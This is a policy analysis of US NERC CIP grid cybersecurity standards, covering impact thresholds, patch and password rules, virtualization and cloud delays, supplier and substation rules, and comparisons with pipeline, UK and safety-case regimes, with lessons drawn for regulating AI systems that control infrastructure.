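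FERC staff found two arrangements of this kind in their 2026 audits, according to Ampyx Cyber. An unregistered parent company or a shared contractor ran generation for several registered operators from a single control center. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its systems low, and none of their rating procedures considered the total. An auditor who visited only one operator could have found an accurate calculation for its plants and nothing in the file to suggest a problem.

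Two cases from a handful of audits are weak evidence of how common this is, but NERC treats it as a priority. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that aggregated control is on the list of topics NERC wants Regional Entities to focus on in 2027. The list also adds the requirement that companies review their impact ratings at least every 15 months.

FERC has approved a fix for a related problem in transmission, where companies disagreed about whether a control room "controls" equipment it is able but not authorized to operate. Under the revision in FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), a transmission owner has a control center if it can control equipment at two or more locations through its remote control system. The revision gives each transmission line points according to its voltage and generally sets the medium-impact threshold at 6,000 points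 per control center. It exempts some local systems that mainly serve their own customers. The definition for generator operators is unchanged, so identifying a shared control room like the contractor's will still depend on somebody adding up the plants.

### Plants that ran before anyone registered them

Thresholds work only if companies apply them in time. FERC's 2026 audits also found new plants that were selling power before anyone had rated their computer systems, according to Ampyx Cyber. They were inverter-based resources, a category that includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Most such plants become part of the bulk electric system when they exceed 75 MVA at a common connection of at least 100 kilovolts. Some owners had not registered with NERC, while others had registered but never applied the rating criteria to the new plants.

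Much of the trouble came from building in phases. A 200 MVA solar farm built in four equal phases crosses the threshold when the second phase enters commercial operation, and NERC expects it to be registered by then. Several owners told the auditors that they had planned to wait to register until every phase was complete. One plant ran above the threshold for more than a year before its owner registered it.

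FERC staff attributed this to owners misunderstanding, or not knowing, how NERC defines the start of commercial operation. The misunderstanding was convenient for owners, because NERC expects a plant to comply fully with every applicable standard from the day its registration takes effect. Unlike checkbox compliance, late registration leaves no compliance file, not even a misleading one, so Regional Entities would have to look for missing plants in other records, such as lists of generators that have connected to the grid.

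### Stronger minimum rules for low-impact sites

Regulators can also reduce the danger from combined sites without working out which ones belong together. Most of the systems that CIP covers are rated low impact, but an attacker who hit many of them at once could do far more damage than that rating implies. FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11 on March 19 to address such coordinated attacks. The new standard does not change the impact ratings, but it strengthens the minimum protections for low-impact sites reachable over an outside network.

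Companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other credentials in transit, and detect malicious traffic to or between these sites. The existing rule requires detection only for vendors' remote access, while the new one covers all traffic in and out. In the example of the four operators, each plant with an outside connection would get these protections even if nobody noticed the shared control room. A company could still avoid the new controls by disconnecting a site, but this time doing so would remove much of the danger the controls address.

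Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard was incomplete. Haddad argued that detection without a duty to respond lets attackers stay in the network and move to other systems. Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and a requirement to divide networks, or provide equivalent protection, so that an intruder at a minor site could not easily reach a major one. FERC declined to add these requirements. It noted that companies must already have incident response plans for low-impact systems, and that NERC intended to develop guidance on improving them.

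The objection about response seems right to me as a point about audit design. A company could install a detector, file the alerts and act on them slowly without clearly breaking the new requirement.

Auditors will also have a less detailed list to check against than at larger sites, because CIP-002 requires companies to list the sites that contain low-impact systems but not the systems themselves.

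FERC expects all 1,673 US companies subject to the CIP standards to need new documentation, at about $14,900 each over three years. It estimates that the 406 small companies among them will each also spend about $19,000 once to implement the standard. A small company would therefore spend nearly 80% as much on documentation as on implementation.

### Judgment or thresholds

In principle, utilities could have caught the shared control room using their own judgment. The original definition of a critical asset was based on its effect on the grid, and a company was free to consider several plants failing together. But it had little to gain from doing so, and an auditor who disagreed with its method had no numerical threshold to cite. When the lists looked too short, Assante could only ask companies to look again and promise a review.

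Thresholds have worked better as a basis for enforcement. FERC staff could identify the errors they found between 2024 and 2026 by comparing a company's ratings with the text of the standard. But a threshold misses combined risk when a company counts only what it owns or operates. Counting everything an attacker could take over from one place catches more of that risk.

CIP-002-8 also bases the severity of a rating error on how many systems are rated too low. If a company has no more than 100 high- and medium-impact systems and rates five or fewer of them too low, the violation falls in the lowest of four severity levels, even if one of those systems controls 2,000 MW. However, NERC gives the whole requirement a "high" risk factor, so a penalty isn't necessarily small.

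### The terms an AI rule would need

An AI rule that applies when a system "controls" infrastructure, as Montana's does, should define "controls" by what the system is able to do. FERC's new definition for transmission owners is a useful model. An AI tool whose account can change the settings of a pump or a generator would then fall under the rule, even if company policy requires a person to make every decision.

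A rule based on capability alone would leave out a system that only gives advice, even if operators always follow its advice. CIP's 15-minute test could help. It covers a computer if its failure or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes, and companies may not take backup equipment into account when they apply it. A similar AI rule could cover any system whose errors might affect equipment before a person had time to check them. A company could not exclude a system by arguing that a human reviewer should catch its mistakes, because the rule ought to test whether the reviewer does.

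A regulator could make the EU's term "safety component" auditable by defining the danger with a number, such as how many customers would lose water or power. It could also presume, as Assante suggested, that the rule covers an AI system until the operator shows otherwise. To find out how often companies claim exclusions, it would need to collect and compare the reasons for them that the EU already requires providers to document.

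The rule would also have to say how to add up the capacity a system can affect. If one vendor's model adjusts the output of 40 plants of 50 MW each, every plant looks minor on its own, but a faulty update could disturb 2,000 MW. The rule could capture this by counting everything that a single model, account or update can affect. Operators may not know who else uses the model, so the vendor would have to supply the total.

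Finally, an AI system's rating can become too low without anyone at the utility requesting a change. A vendor may add features to software the utility already uses, or a new permission may let a read-only tool issue commands. In an article for Ampyx Cyber, Keirsten Brager links this problem to FERC's findings on phased plants and shared control rooms, although FERC did not attribute those findings to AI. Brager suggests reopening the approval after changes to a tool's permissions, its connections, the model version or the points at which a person must approve an action. Under CIP-002's 15-month review cycle alone, a tool could control equipment for more than a year before anyone had to reconsider its rating.

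## Rules that prescribe the exact control

Once a company rates a system high or medium impact, it must follow detailed rules for looking after that system. Tom Alrich, a consultant who has blogged about the standards since 2013, writes in *What I am proposing for cloud "regulation"* that about half of the CIP requirements are prescriptive. The rules on patches, passwords and configuration show how much security prescriptive rules can provide, and how a company can follow them exactly and still be vulnerable.

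### The 35-day patch review

A published patch can show attackers where a flaw is, so a company that misses the patch has a known weakness. *Security Patch Management*, from the Regional Entity Texas RE, describes flaws in third-party software as a common route for attacks through suppliers.

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires companies to handle security patches in four steps. The company must name the sources it will watch for patches, such as the maker of its control system. At least every 35 days, it must work out which newly released patches apply to its equipment. Within another 35 days, it must install each applicable patch or have a dated plan for dealing with the flaw. It must then carry out any such plan on time, unless a designated senior manager or a delegate approves a change or an extension.

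Some patches have to wait for a planned outage because they can disrupt running equipment, so the rule sets a deadline for deciding what to do about a flaw but not for fixing it. According to the drafters' guidance, it is not strictly an "install every security patch" requirement. A patch released the day after one review can wait 34 days for the next review and 35 more for a decision, almost ten weeks in all. If the company chooses to write a plan for dealing with the flaw, the standard sets no maximum time for completing it, and the deadline can be an event such as the next outage of at least two days.

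A plan that lists only measures already taken counts as complete once it is written. That is sensible if the company has already switched off the vulnerable service, but an auditor who checks only the dates could not tell such a plan from a bad one. The deadlines are also the same for a minor flaw as for one that attackers are using, unlike in the 2022 pipeline directive. If a device's vendor no longer exists and nobody else issues patches for it, the company doesn't have to name a source for patches, so some of the equipment that is hardest to protect needs the least patching paperwork.

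Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a set of slides for utilities, includes questions about how a company stores its compliance documents and whether it tracks all the equipment the rule covers. The second question matters more for security, because nobody will look for patches for a machine the company doesn't track.

### Passwords

The password rule in the same standard is meant to stop attackers from guessing passwords or looking up factory-set ones in a manual. Companies must change known default passwords. If a user needs only a password to log in, that password must have at least eight characters and at least three types of character, such as capitals, lowercase letters and digits. On high-impact systems, and on medium-impact ones reachable over an outside network, users must also change these passwords at least every 15 months where the equipment allows it.

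Where possible, an administrator sets the system to reject passwords that break the password rule and saves a screenshot of the settings for the auditor. On equipment that cannot enforce the rule, staff follow a written procedure and may attest that they did. An auditor can compare the screenshot with the machine's actual settings, but an attestation is much harder to check.

"Password1" satisfies the length and complexity rules, though an attacker would try it early. A random string of 16 lowercase letters fails because it uses only one type of character, even though there are over six million times as many such strings as eight-character passwords drawn from all 95 printable characters on a US keyboard. Length and character types are easy to check in a settings menu, but they are a poor measure of how hard a password is to guess.

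The rule also makes allowances for old equipment, so if a device accepts only four digits, a four-digit code complies, even though an attacker has at most 10,000 to try. The standard requires a lock or an alert after repeated wrong guesses only for high-impact systems and medium-impact control centers, so a device at a medium-impact substation needs neither. An attacker would still have to get past the barriers that other CIP standards require around the device. The rule does reward one real improvement by exempting companies that require a second credential, such as a security token, from the length, complexity and 15-month requirements.

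### The configuration baseline

An intruder who installs a program or opens a network port changes a machine's configuration, and so does a technician who makes a mistake. To prevent and detect unauthorized changes, the current version of CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline, a record of how each machine or group of machines should be configured. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the next version, shows the text it replaces. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the commercial and open-source software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches.

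Somebody must authorize each change that departs from the baseline. The company must determine beforehand which security controls the change could affect and verify afterwards that they still work. It has 30 days to update the baseline. On high-impact systems, it must also test the change first where feasible. Before installing new software, it must check that the software comes from the real supplier and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

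Installing one patch on a medium-impact system can therefore generate six records: the patch evaluation, the authorization, the source check, the installation, the security check and the updated baseline. Alrich reports that people often cite the patch and baseline rules as the most prescriptive in CIP and among the most expensive of all NERC's requirements, including its reliability rules.

Much of this work would be worth doing even without an auditor, since a company that suspects a break-in needs to know what should be on its machines. But the five items miss some important changes. A technician could turn off malware alerts or weaken a password setting without changing the baseline, so the baseline rule would not require authorization, although the result might violate CIP-007. Yet a company that tests a change thoroughly but updates the record on day 31 has broken the rule. The new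 version replaces the five-item list with a requirement that companies authorize any change that alters how a technical security control behaves. Its examples include changes to alerts, malware protection and login methods.

### Why regulators and companies choose exact rules

An auditor can enforce a prescriptive rule without knowing more about security than the company's own engineers. If a company reviewed its patches on March 1 and again on April 10, the second review was late, whatever the company argues about risk. Fixed rules are well suited to providing the baseline of security that Sahin and colleagues' interviewees credited to CIP. According to Peterson's *Why Checklists Win*, such rules are also easier to write, because a regulator can take the controls from existing guidance.

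Exact wording leaves less room for dispute. CIP-007 also has an outcome-based requirement to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code", and Alrich explains that an auditor who thinks a company's method is too weak may have no text to cite against it. With the patch rule, the auditor and the company can both count the days, though they may still disagree about which equipment the rule covers. Alrich notes that the industry has argued since 2016 about the meaning of "programmable" and "routable", two words in NERC's definitions.

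Fixed steps could help a small utility that has nobody able to design a patching program. It can follow the steps itself, hire a contractor to follow them, or copy a neighbor's procedure. This benefit is probably modest in the grid, because the three rules apply only to high- and medium-impact systems, and many small companies have no such systems. The benefit may be larger for water companies, which are often small, if a future rule covers them.

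Executives have their own reasons to prefer a checklist. A regulation exposes the company to fines, and Peterson argues that executives can manage this risk with more certainty if the rule names the controls. A checklist also makes a budget easier to defend, since a security manager can point to a requirement and a deadline. After a damaging attack, having followed a checklist protects the company more than its customers, because the company can say it did what the regulator considered good practice. Under a risk-based rule, the company would have chosen the failed measures itself.

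The budget argument also has a drawback. Peterson says that under CIP, compliance absorbed the available resources, and that companies may delay or abandon better protections if no rule requires them. Peterson offers no figures, but the incentive is clear, because companies can be fined for skipping a required control but not for skipping a better optional one. Peterson also thinks regulators get into more trouble for leaving a control out than for including too many, so checklists tend to grow.

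### Twelve years to make room for virtual machines

The main weakness of an exact rule is that it is written for the technology of its time. The current CIP standards treat a computer as a physical device together with the software and data inside it. But one physical server can run several virtual machines, which software can create, copy, move or delete as needed, so a baseline for each device can go out of date very quickly. A rule that named the approved version of an AI model would have the same problem.

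Virtual machines had become common in business computing while the standards were still designed for physical devices, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). NERC began the project that eventually accommodated virtual machines in March 2016, when its standards committee approved a request for revisions. The committee accepted the request that July, after two rounds of comments.

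The first draft did not go to a ballot until January 2021. The drafting team had other work, and Alrich (2017) reported that changing one definition and the requirement based on it had taken almost all of the team's time for more than six months. Alrich warned that each virtualization change would need drafting, two to four ballots and several revisions.

About 133 companies commented on the first draft. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2021) records that the team had proposed retiring the term "Electronic Security Perimeter" because some newer network designs have no single fixed boundary. Companies wanted to keep the term, so the team restored it with a broader definition. The team refused to change another term from plural to singular because every company would have had to update its compliance documents.

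Voters rejected all the revisions in the second round, according to New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2021). In April 2022 they passed everything except the new CIP-007, the standard with the patch and password rules, according to the council's 2022 summary. CIP-010-5 went through two more rounds before the final ballot in April 2024, perhaps because the standards share definitions.

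For CIP-010-5, 39 months passed between the start of the first comment and ballot period and the end of the last. The periods themselves took up less than ten of those months. The rest fell between rounds, including a full year from October 2022 to October 2023. Shortening the comment periods would therefore have saved little time. Most of the 39 months went into finding wording that enough companies would accept.

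NERC's board adopted the eleven revised standards on May 9, 2024, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Eleven NERC CIP Reliability Standards* (2024). NERC filed them with FERC in July 2024 and corrected some errors in May 2025. FERC proposed approving them in September 2025 and approved them on March 19, 2026, ten years after the project began. The order took effect on May 26, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), but the new standards do not become mandatory until 2028. FERC lets companies adopt them early on any of three dates, the first in late November 2026.

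This delay didn't necessarily make the grid less secure. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told FERC that virtualization can isolate systems from one another and reduce dependence on particular hardware, but Morgan Lewis warns that a configuration error can do more damage when several systems share equipment. The delay did make it hard for companies to weigh these effects for themselves, because they could not be sure of passing an audit under the old wording.

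The new standards are also less prescriptive. FERC says they focus on security objectives and let each company choose the approach that suits its systems. They should therefore go out of date more slowly, but auditors lose some of the fixed tests that made the old rules easy to enforce.

### Why control systems have stayed out of the cloud

Utilities have largely kept their high- and medium-impact systems out of the cloud, where a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs software for its customers in its own data centers. The CIP standards do not prohibit or even mention cloud hosting. According to Alrich, the obstacle is that auditors of the patch and baseline rules need records from individual devices, while a cloud provider spreads a system over many machines and keeps moving its parts between them. Alrich doubts that any provider would supply such records, even if it could.

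Independent auditors check cloud providers' security, often under the international standard ISO 27001 or FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services. Alrich considers the audit reports sufficient evidence that a provider handles risks such as missing patches and unauthorized changes. But Morgan Lewis points out that under the current rules, certificates can support a utility's case but not replace compliance with CIP. If the provider cannot produce the evidence CIP requires, the auditor will often record a violation by the utility.

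NERC recognized the problem in 2018 and began with the easier part, the storage of sensitive grid information in the cloud. Revised rules for this took effect on January 1, 2024, though Alrich saw only modest use of them by late 2025 and blamed a lack of guidance on how to comply. Moving the control systems has taken longer. In 2021, the virtualization team told companies that cloud hosting was outside its scope. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address the subject in the 2026 order, but FERC also ruled it out of scope.

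A separate drafting team began work on the cloud in the summer of 2024. By November 2025 it was preparing a white paper and planning a parallel "100-series" of standards for cloud systems. Alrich, a critic of the plan, made a rough estimate that writing mandatory rules for 16 cloud-specific risks would take about 27 years. The estimate assumes that the team takes the risks one at a time, with 250 hours of meetings per risk and 150 hours a year. Even if each risk took half as long, the work would take more than 13 years. Alrich suggests about seven small changes to the existing standards and voluntary guidelines for the new risks.

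Utilities kept their control centers out of the cloud because of how the CIP rules define a device, before anybody had decided whether the cloud was safe enough. A regulator might reasonably have forbidden cloud control centers because an outage at one large provider could affect many utilities at once, and a flaw in the isolation between customers could let one customer reach another's systems.

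### A faster standard with a similar wait

NERC can write a standard much faster than this. FERC ordered it to develop requirements for monitoring traffic inside protected networks, to detect intruders who had already passed the outer barriers. NERC's standards committee approved the request in March 2023, and the first ballot was due to open that December with a 35-day comment period, according to NERC's *CIP-007-X* (2023). The requirements, first planned as an addition to CIP-007, became a new standard, CIP-015. NERC had approved it by late May 2024 (Stradford and Fitzgerald, 2024).

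| Step | Virtualization standards | CIP-015, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Committee approves the request for posting | March 2016 | March 2023 |
| First comment and ballot period opens | January 2021 | December 2023 |
| NERC approves | May 2024 | By late May 2024 |
| FERC's order takes effect | May 2026 | September 2025 |
| Compliance becomes mandatory | 2028 | From October 2028 |

FERC's order probably helped CIP-015 pass quickly. NERC's board can adopt a standard written in response to a regulator's directive even if the industry votes it down, as Utility Dive reported during a dispute over winter preparations at power plants. Companies that vote against such a standard therefore risk losing their say over its wording. But an order does not guarantee speed. The revision of the substation security rule also began with one and took three and a half years to pass its last ballot, and IESO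 traces the virtualization project to a FERC order too. CIP-015 was also a narrower project, because it added one subject, while the virtualization team had to revise eleven standards and the definitions that connect them.

Both sets of rules were drafted quickly, and NERC approved them by the end of May 2024, but companies don't have to comply with either until 2028. CIP-015 will apply first to high-impact systems and to medium-impact control centers with outside network connections, according to Ampyx Cyber. Other medium-impact systems with such connections follow in October 2030. The second version of CIP-015 extends monitoring to the systems that control access to protected areas and networks. Voters passed it on March 5, 2026, according to Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready*, and FERC approved it that August in a two-page order that nobody opposed. Its last requirements take effect in October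 2031. Companies need some of this time to buy and install equipment, but until the requirements take effect, an attacker who gets inside a network may face no required monitoring.

The older rules could also make it harder to comply with the new one. Many of the services that could do this monitoring run in the cloud. Alrich expects auditors to class them as systems that monitor access to the protected network, which would subject them to more than 50 other CIP requirements and their parts, including the patch and baseline rules. The providers could not supply the device records those rules require. Unless NERC changes the wording by October 2028, utilities may have to avoid many of the services that could help them comply with CIP-015.

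## Rules that set an outcome or require a risk plan

Utilities that find the patch and baseline rules wasteful often want rules that let them choose the method. In Energy Central's *Was this the first risk-based CIP requirement?*, Alrich reports asking a few compliance staff how much of their CIP spending improved security and how much only proved compliance. They put the security share at between 35 and 70 percent. These were guesses by people with reason to resent the paperwork, but even the highest leaves 30 percent of the spending for proving compliance. Letting a company choose its own method might free some of that money, but the company might also choose an undemanding method and pass its audits by following it.

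NERC has moved toward flexible rules since 2016, when a drafting team was trying to repair a requirement on outside connections to low-impact sites. Companies and auditors had argued over whether a device like a firewall eliminated a connection or only restricted it. The team gave up trying to define a fixed set of acceptable measures. Under the requirement, a company must now permit only necessary electronic access, "as determined by the Responsible Entity". In 2024, Alrich was reasonably sure that NERC had developed no new prescriptive CIP requirement since version 5, and certain that it never would again.

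### A supplier rule in five sentences

A utility can follow every rule about its own machines and still install a product that somebody tampered with before delivery. In July 2016, FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on this risk and warned against a one-size-fits-all rule. In Energy Central's *Has CIP-013 worked?*, Alrich argues that only a risk-based rule could have succeeded, because the standard applies to utilities but is aimed at their suppliers. A utility can reasonably expect the maker of its main control software to meet ISO 27001. A firm that maintains equipment at one power plant would probably drop the customer rather than pay for an ISO 27001 audit. The utility therefore has to match its demands to the risk each supplier poses.

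The resulting standard, CIP-013, consists of five sentences. A utility must write a plan for identifying and assessing cybersecurity risks from vendors' products and services. The plan must also cover six listed items, such as how vendors disclose known vulnerabilities. The utility must carry out the plan and review it every 15 months. These duties have applied to high- and medium-impact systems since October 1, 2020.

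Some utilities initially took the six items to be the whole standard. The items resembled the requirements utilities were used to, while the general duty to identify risks didn't specify any. Alrich, who attended some of the drafting meetings, says the team collected the six from remarks scattered through FERC's order rather than choosing them as the most important supplier risks.

An auditor could still challenge a plan that covered only the six. Alrich suggests asking what the utility had done about attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in the company's software updates. The auditor could also ask why the plan left out risks on a list of 60 criteria from the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an industry group. In hindsight, Alrich thinks the standard should have named about ten areas of risk and required a written reason for leaving any out. Auditors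 could then have checked that a company had considered each area, and the company would still have decided what to do about it.

Alrich nevertheless concludes that CIP-013 worked. As far as Alrich knows, a substantial majority of the utilities it covers assessed their risks well, because NATF and others supplied the guidance that the standard lacked.

FERC's auditors were more critical. FERC's *2023 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2023) reports only one finding under the planning requirement in three years, but staff cautioned that the low count did not show that the industry had reduced the risk. Some companies evaluated every vendor consistently. Others had unclear processes that lacked rigor, and staff saw multiple cases of companies not following their own plans. FERC's later proposal to strengthen the rule, in the Federal Register (2024), said that only a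 minority of companies had comprehensive processes and that the others typically relied on yes-or-no vendor questionnaires.

Many plans had no procedure for dealing with a risk once the company had found it, and the standard mostly didn't require one. A utility could record that a supplier had weak security, buy the product anyway, do nothing more and still comply. The standard also exempted contracts that predated it. On several occasions, staff found that equipment bought under these contracts carried risks the company's plan could have reduced.

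These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Alrich relied on what people in the industry said, while FERC's staff examined the plans directly but audited only several companies a year. The staff's most telling observation is that most of the companies complied but security risks remained. That alone doesn't mean CIP-013 is checkbox compliance, because even a yes-or-no questionnaire may have led some vendors to fix a problem before answering.

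### Putting deadlines into a flexible rule

NERC's staff had noticed the same weaknesses. In September 2023 they proposed a revision that would specify when a company had to assess a supplier and require the company to respond to the risks it found. NERC's Standards Committee declined to proceed. A year later, FERC proposed to order similar changes, and in September 2025 it ordered most of them.

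| Weakness in CIP-013 | What FERC proposed in 2024 | What FERC ordered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An assessment may be out of date when the equipment goes in | A maximum time between assessment and installation | Adopted; NERC chooses the length |
| A supplier may change during a long contract | Periodic reassessment | Adopted; companies need not renegotiate contracts |
| Companies take vendors' answers on trust | Steps to check the answers | Dropped |
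| Companies need not respond to most risks | A process to document, track and respond to every risk found | Adopted; no set method |
| Other equipment on the same protected network is largely exempt | Include it | Adopted |

Most companies that commented wanted to set their own triggers for a new assessment, such as a change in a supplier's ownership. Amazon's cloud division argued that a fixed interval could miss a sudden change in risk. Trade associations worried that an expired assessment might keep a utility from installing a spare part after a breakdown. FERC agreed that companies would probably find more risks by using their own criteria than by following a calendar, but it wanted a maximum interval in case those criteria never triggered a new assessment. An auditor can check the resulting deadline, but it is only part of the rule. A year after Alrich's prediction, then, FERC ordered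 NERC to write a new deadline into the most flexible of its cybersecurity standards.

The dropped proposal matters most for checkbox compliance. Nobody disputed that relying on vendors' unchecked answers is a security risk. Companies objected that they didn't know what they would have to show an auditor, that checking would be a heavy burden, that they had little leverage over vendors, and that outside audits were costly and not always available. FERC was persuaded and left the checking voluntary. The rule will require companies to keep their assessments recent and track the results, but a company may still base the assessments on whatever the vendor chose to say. An operator buying an AI model would have the same difficulty checking the developer's claims about testing.

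Alrich says the drafters of the first CIP standards made the requirements prescriptive because they expected companies to be able to accept a risk instead, and that FERC left NERC with "the worst of both worlds" when it removed that option in 2008. Under the 2025 order, a company may again accept a supplier risk if it documents and tracks it. A careless company could comply by keeping a long register of accepted risks, but an auditor could at least use the register to ask why a severe risk had been on it for three years.

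NERC has until March 2027 to file the new wording. By July 2026 it had proposed a revised standard, CIP-013-4, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*.

### When every substation owner used its own method

The physical security standard, CIP-014, went through a similar correction. It requires the owners of large substations to identify which ones could destabilize the grid if an attacker disabled them, assess the threats to those sites, and write a plan to protect them. In its request to revise the standard, NERC (2023) said it had deliberately left the assessment method open because companies' circumstances differ.

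Companies used this freedom unevenly. NERC told FERC that some had not supplied the technical studies it expected or had not justified the choices they made in them, and that this had led to findings of noncompliance. Auditors may have found it easier to fault these studies than the supplier plans because power engineers have long-established methods for simulating the loss of equipment. A weak study also does more damage than a weak supplier questionnaire, because if it wrongly concludes that a substation isn't critical, the company doesn't have to protect the site.

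CIP-014-4, which FERC approved in September 2026, has ten requirements, up from six in the old version. Companies must document their method and run two kinds of study, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026). A steady-state study shows whether the remaining lines could carry the power once the grid had settled after an attack. A dynamic study simulates the seconds before the grid settles, when generators can fall out of step with one another and shut down. A company that ran only the steady-state study could miss a collapse during those seconds.

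According to Ampyx Cyber, the new version also has a 1,500-foot proximity rule, which requires a company to consider an attack that disables two neighboring substations together. FERC (2026) expects the changes to make assessments more consistent. In a June 2025 draft, however, NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2025) let each owner choose how to judge whether a substation is critical, as long as it documents the thresholds.

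All this detail concerns which substations need protection, and the requirements for the security plans themselves are substantively unchanged. In 2022, FERC asked whether every substation should have a minimum level of protection, and NERC advised against it. NERC argued that a fixed baseline would ignore differences in the threats that sites face and wouldn't stop a sophisticated attack. It recommended combining security measures with spare equipment and preparation for repairs. CIP-014 still requires no plan for a substation whose loss would black out 42,000 customers, as in Moore County, if the wider grid would stay stable.

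### The pipeline rule and the trouble with measuring security

Pipeline operators went from a prescriptive rule to a flexible one within a year. In May 2021, a ransomware attack took Colonial Pipeline's 5,500-mile system offline for nearly a week. That July, TSA gave operators until August 25 to reset every password on their business systems and until November 23 to reset those on their control equipment. It also required weekly malware scans and allowlisting, which lets only pre-approved programs run.

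After the operators protested, the July 2022 revision replaced most of these terms. It covers only critical systems and lets each operator set its own schedule for changing passwords. An operator that cannot keep to the schedule on some equipment must define other measures to reduce the risk. The revision also replaced the weekly scans with continuous monitoring and dropped the allowlisting requirement.

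Industry and government called the new directive performance-based, although it didn't specify, for example, how well the alternative measures for old passwords must work. Dempsey thinks the label matters because it implies that the regulator is holding companies to a result, such as fewer break-ins, when the regulator has no way to do that. Dempsey also warns governments not to mistake whatever an industry will agree to for a complete set of controls. The directive had no rules on suppliers, for example, and did not expressly require operators to base their plans on a risk assessment.

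TSA kept the power to approve or reject each operator's plan, which NERC's auditors lack under CIP-013. Operators had to submit their plans, and TSA then inspected them against the approved versions. A regulator that reviews plans first can reject an undemanding one, provided its staff can recognize it. When TSA renewed the directive in 2023, it also required operators to assess how well the measures in their plans were working, covering every measure every three years. In November 2024, it proposed a similar permanent regulation for pipelines and railroads.

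Healey (2026), a former White House cyber official, partly answers Dempsey in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*. Healey agrees that security outcomes are usually very hard to measure, but thinks continuous testing could demonstrate some of them. Netflix, for example, deliberately takes parts of its own network offline at random to make sure the service keeps running. A company that did this could answer a regulator's question about recovery by showing that it had recovered from ten outages that day.

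Testing whether a utility meets a required outcome works better for recovery than for prevention. A utility can time how long a backup server takes to replace a failed one, and a rule could set a limit in minutes. It can also hire people to attack its systems, but if they don't get in, the test shows only that those people failed with the methods they tried. Grid operators can't switch off substations at random, so they would have to run many of the tests on backup equipment or replicas. Healey, who advises a company that sells continuous attack testing, concedes that most regulated companies lack the resources for the more advanced methods.

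Dempsey recommends using different kinds of rule for different parts of a problem, as US regulators do for the physical safety of pipelines. Corrosion threatens every steel pipe and engineers understand it well, so the rule prescribes a specific treatment, a low electric current. To prevent bursting, the regulator sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and its thickness. The danger from farmers' plows and construction crews varies by location, so each operator must write its own prevention program. The supplier rule will become a similar mixture when NERC adds a deadline.

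### Britain's graded outcomes

The Cyber Assessment Framework, which the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre first published in 2018, is a more developed version of a flexible rule. Regulators use it to assess companies that provide essential services such as electricity and water. Its 14 principles are divided into about 40 outcomes. An assessor rates each outcome as achieved, not achieved or, for many outcomes, partially achieved.

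One outcome is that a company manages the known vulnerabilities in its systems so that they don't disrupt the essential service. The framework lists signs of success and failure for each outcome. A company fails this one if it doesn't know how exposed it is. To succeed, it has to track newly announced flaws in all the relevant software, deal with them promptly in order of priority, and test its systems regularly, with outside testers confirming the results.

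The framework therefore covers what the 35-day patch check covers, but also whether the company understands its own weaknesses. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, it is still closer to a risk-based rule than an outcome-based one, because its "outcomes" mostly describe how well a company manages security rather than how often attackers succeed.

The agency designed the framework to discourage box-ticking and tells assessors to treat the signs as aids to judgment. A company could still work through them as a checklist, and many companies start by assessing themselves. The results also depend heavily on how people interpret words like "promptly". Healey describes a similar problem with a US Defense Department rule, since withdrawn, that told contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner". A contractor might fix a flaw in a month and then learn that the department had expected it within a week.

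### A safety case nobody tried to disprove

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator cannot start production until the regulator accepts its case. Unlike a CIP-013 plan, a safety case requires the operator to make a claim that others can challenge. For an AI system that adjusts pumps, the claim might be that the system can never raise the pressure above a safe limit because a separate device would cut the power first. A reviewer could ask what happens if that device fails, and an inspector could test the device.

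The British military learned how such a case can become a paperwork exercise after a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot air duct. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

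BAE Systems drew up the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with a second company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the work had missed the key dangers, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and called the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they set out to document its safety with little interest in checking it.

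When BAE presented the work to the ministry as finished, it did not make clear that it had left over 40 percent of the hazards "open" and over 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ approved the case anyway. An independent reviewer is of little use if the reviewer doesn't read the evidence. Anyone who counted the unfinished hazards in the list would have seen the problem, even without expertise in aircraft fuel systems.

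The Haddon-Cave review recommended that the military keep safety cases but make them shorter, and that the people who run the equipment write them so they would be usable. It also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming at the outset that the equipment is safe. People could easily make the same assumption about an AI tool that has given operators good advice for several years. A regulator could counter it by paying a reviewer specifically to find the weakest point in the safety argument.

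### A second set of CIP standards

NERC has proposed a 100-series of objective-based standards, with a counterpart to each existing CIP standard. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), a utility would choose between the old standard and the new one for each system. It could keep a substation under the existing rules, which were written for physical devices, and put a cloud-hosted system under the new ones.

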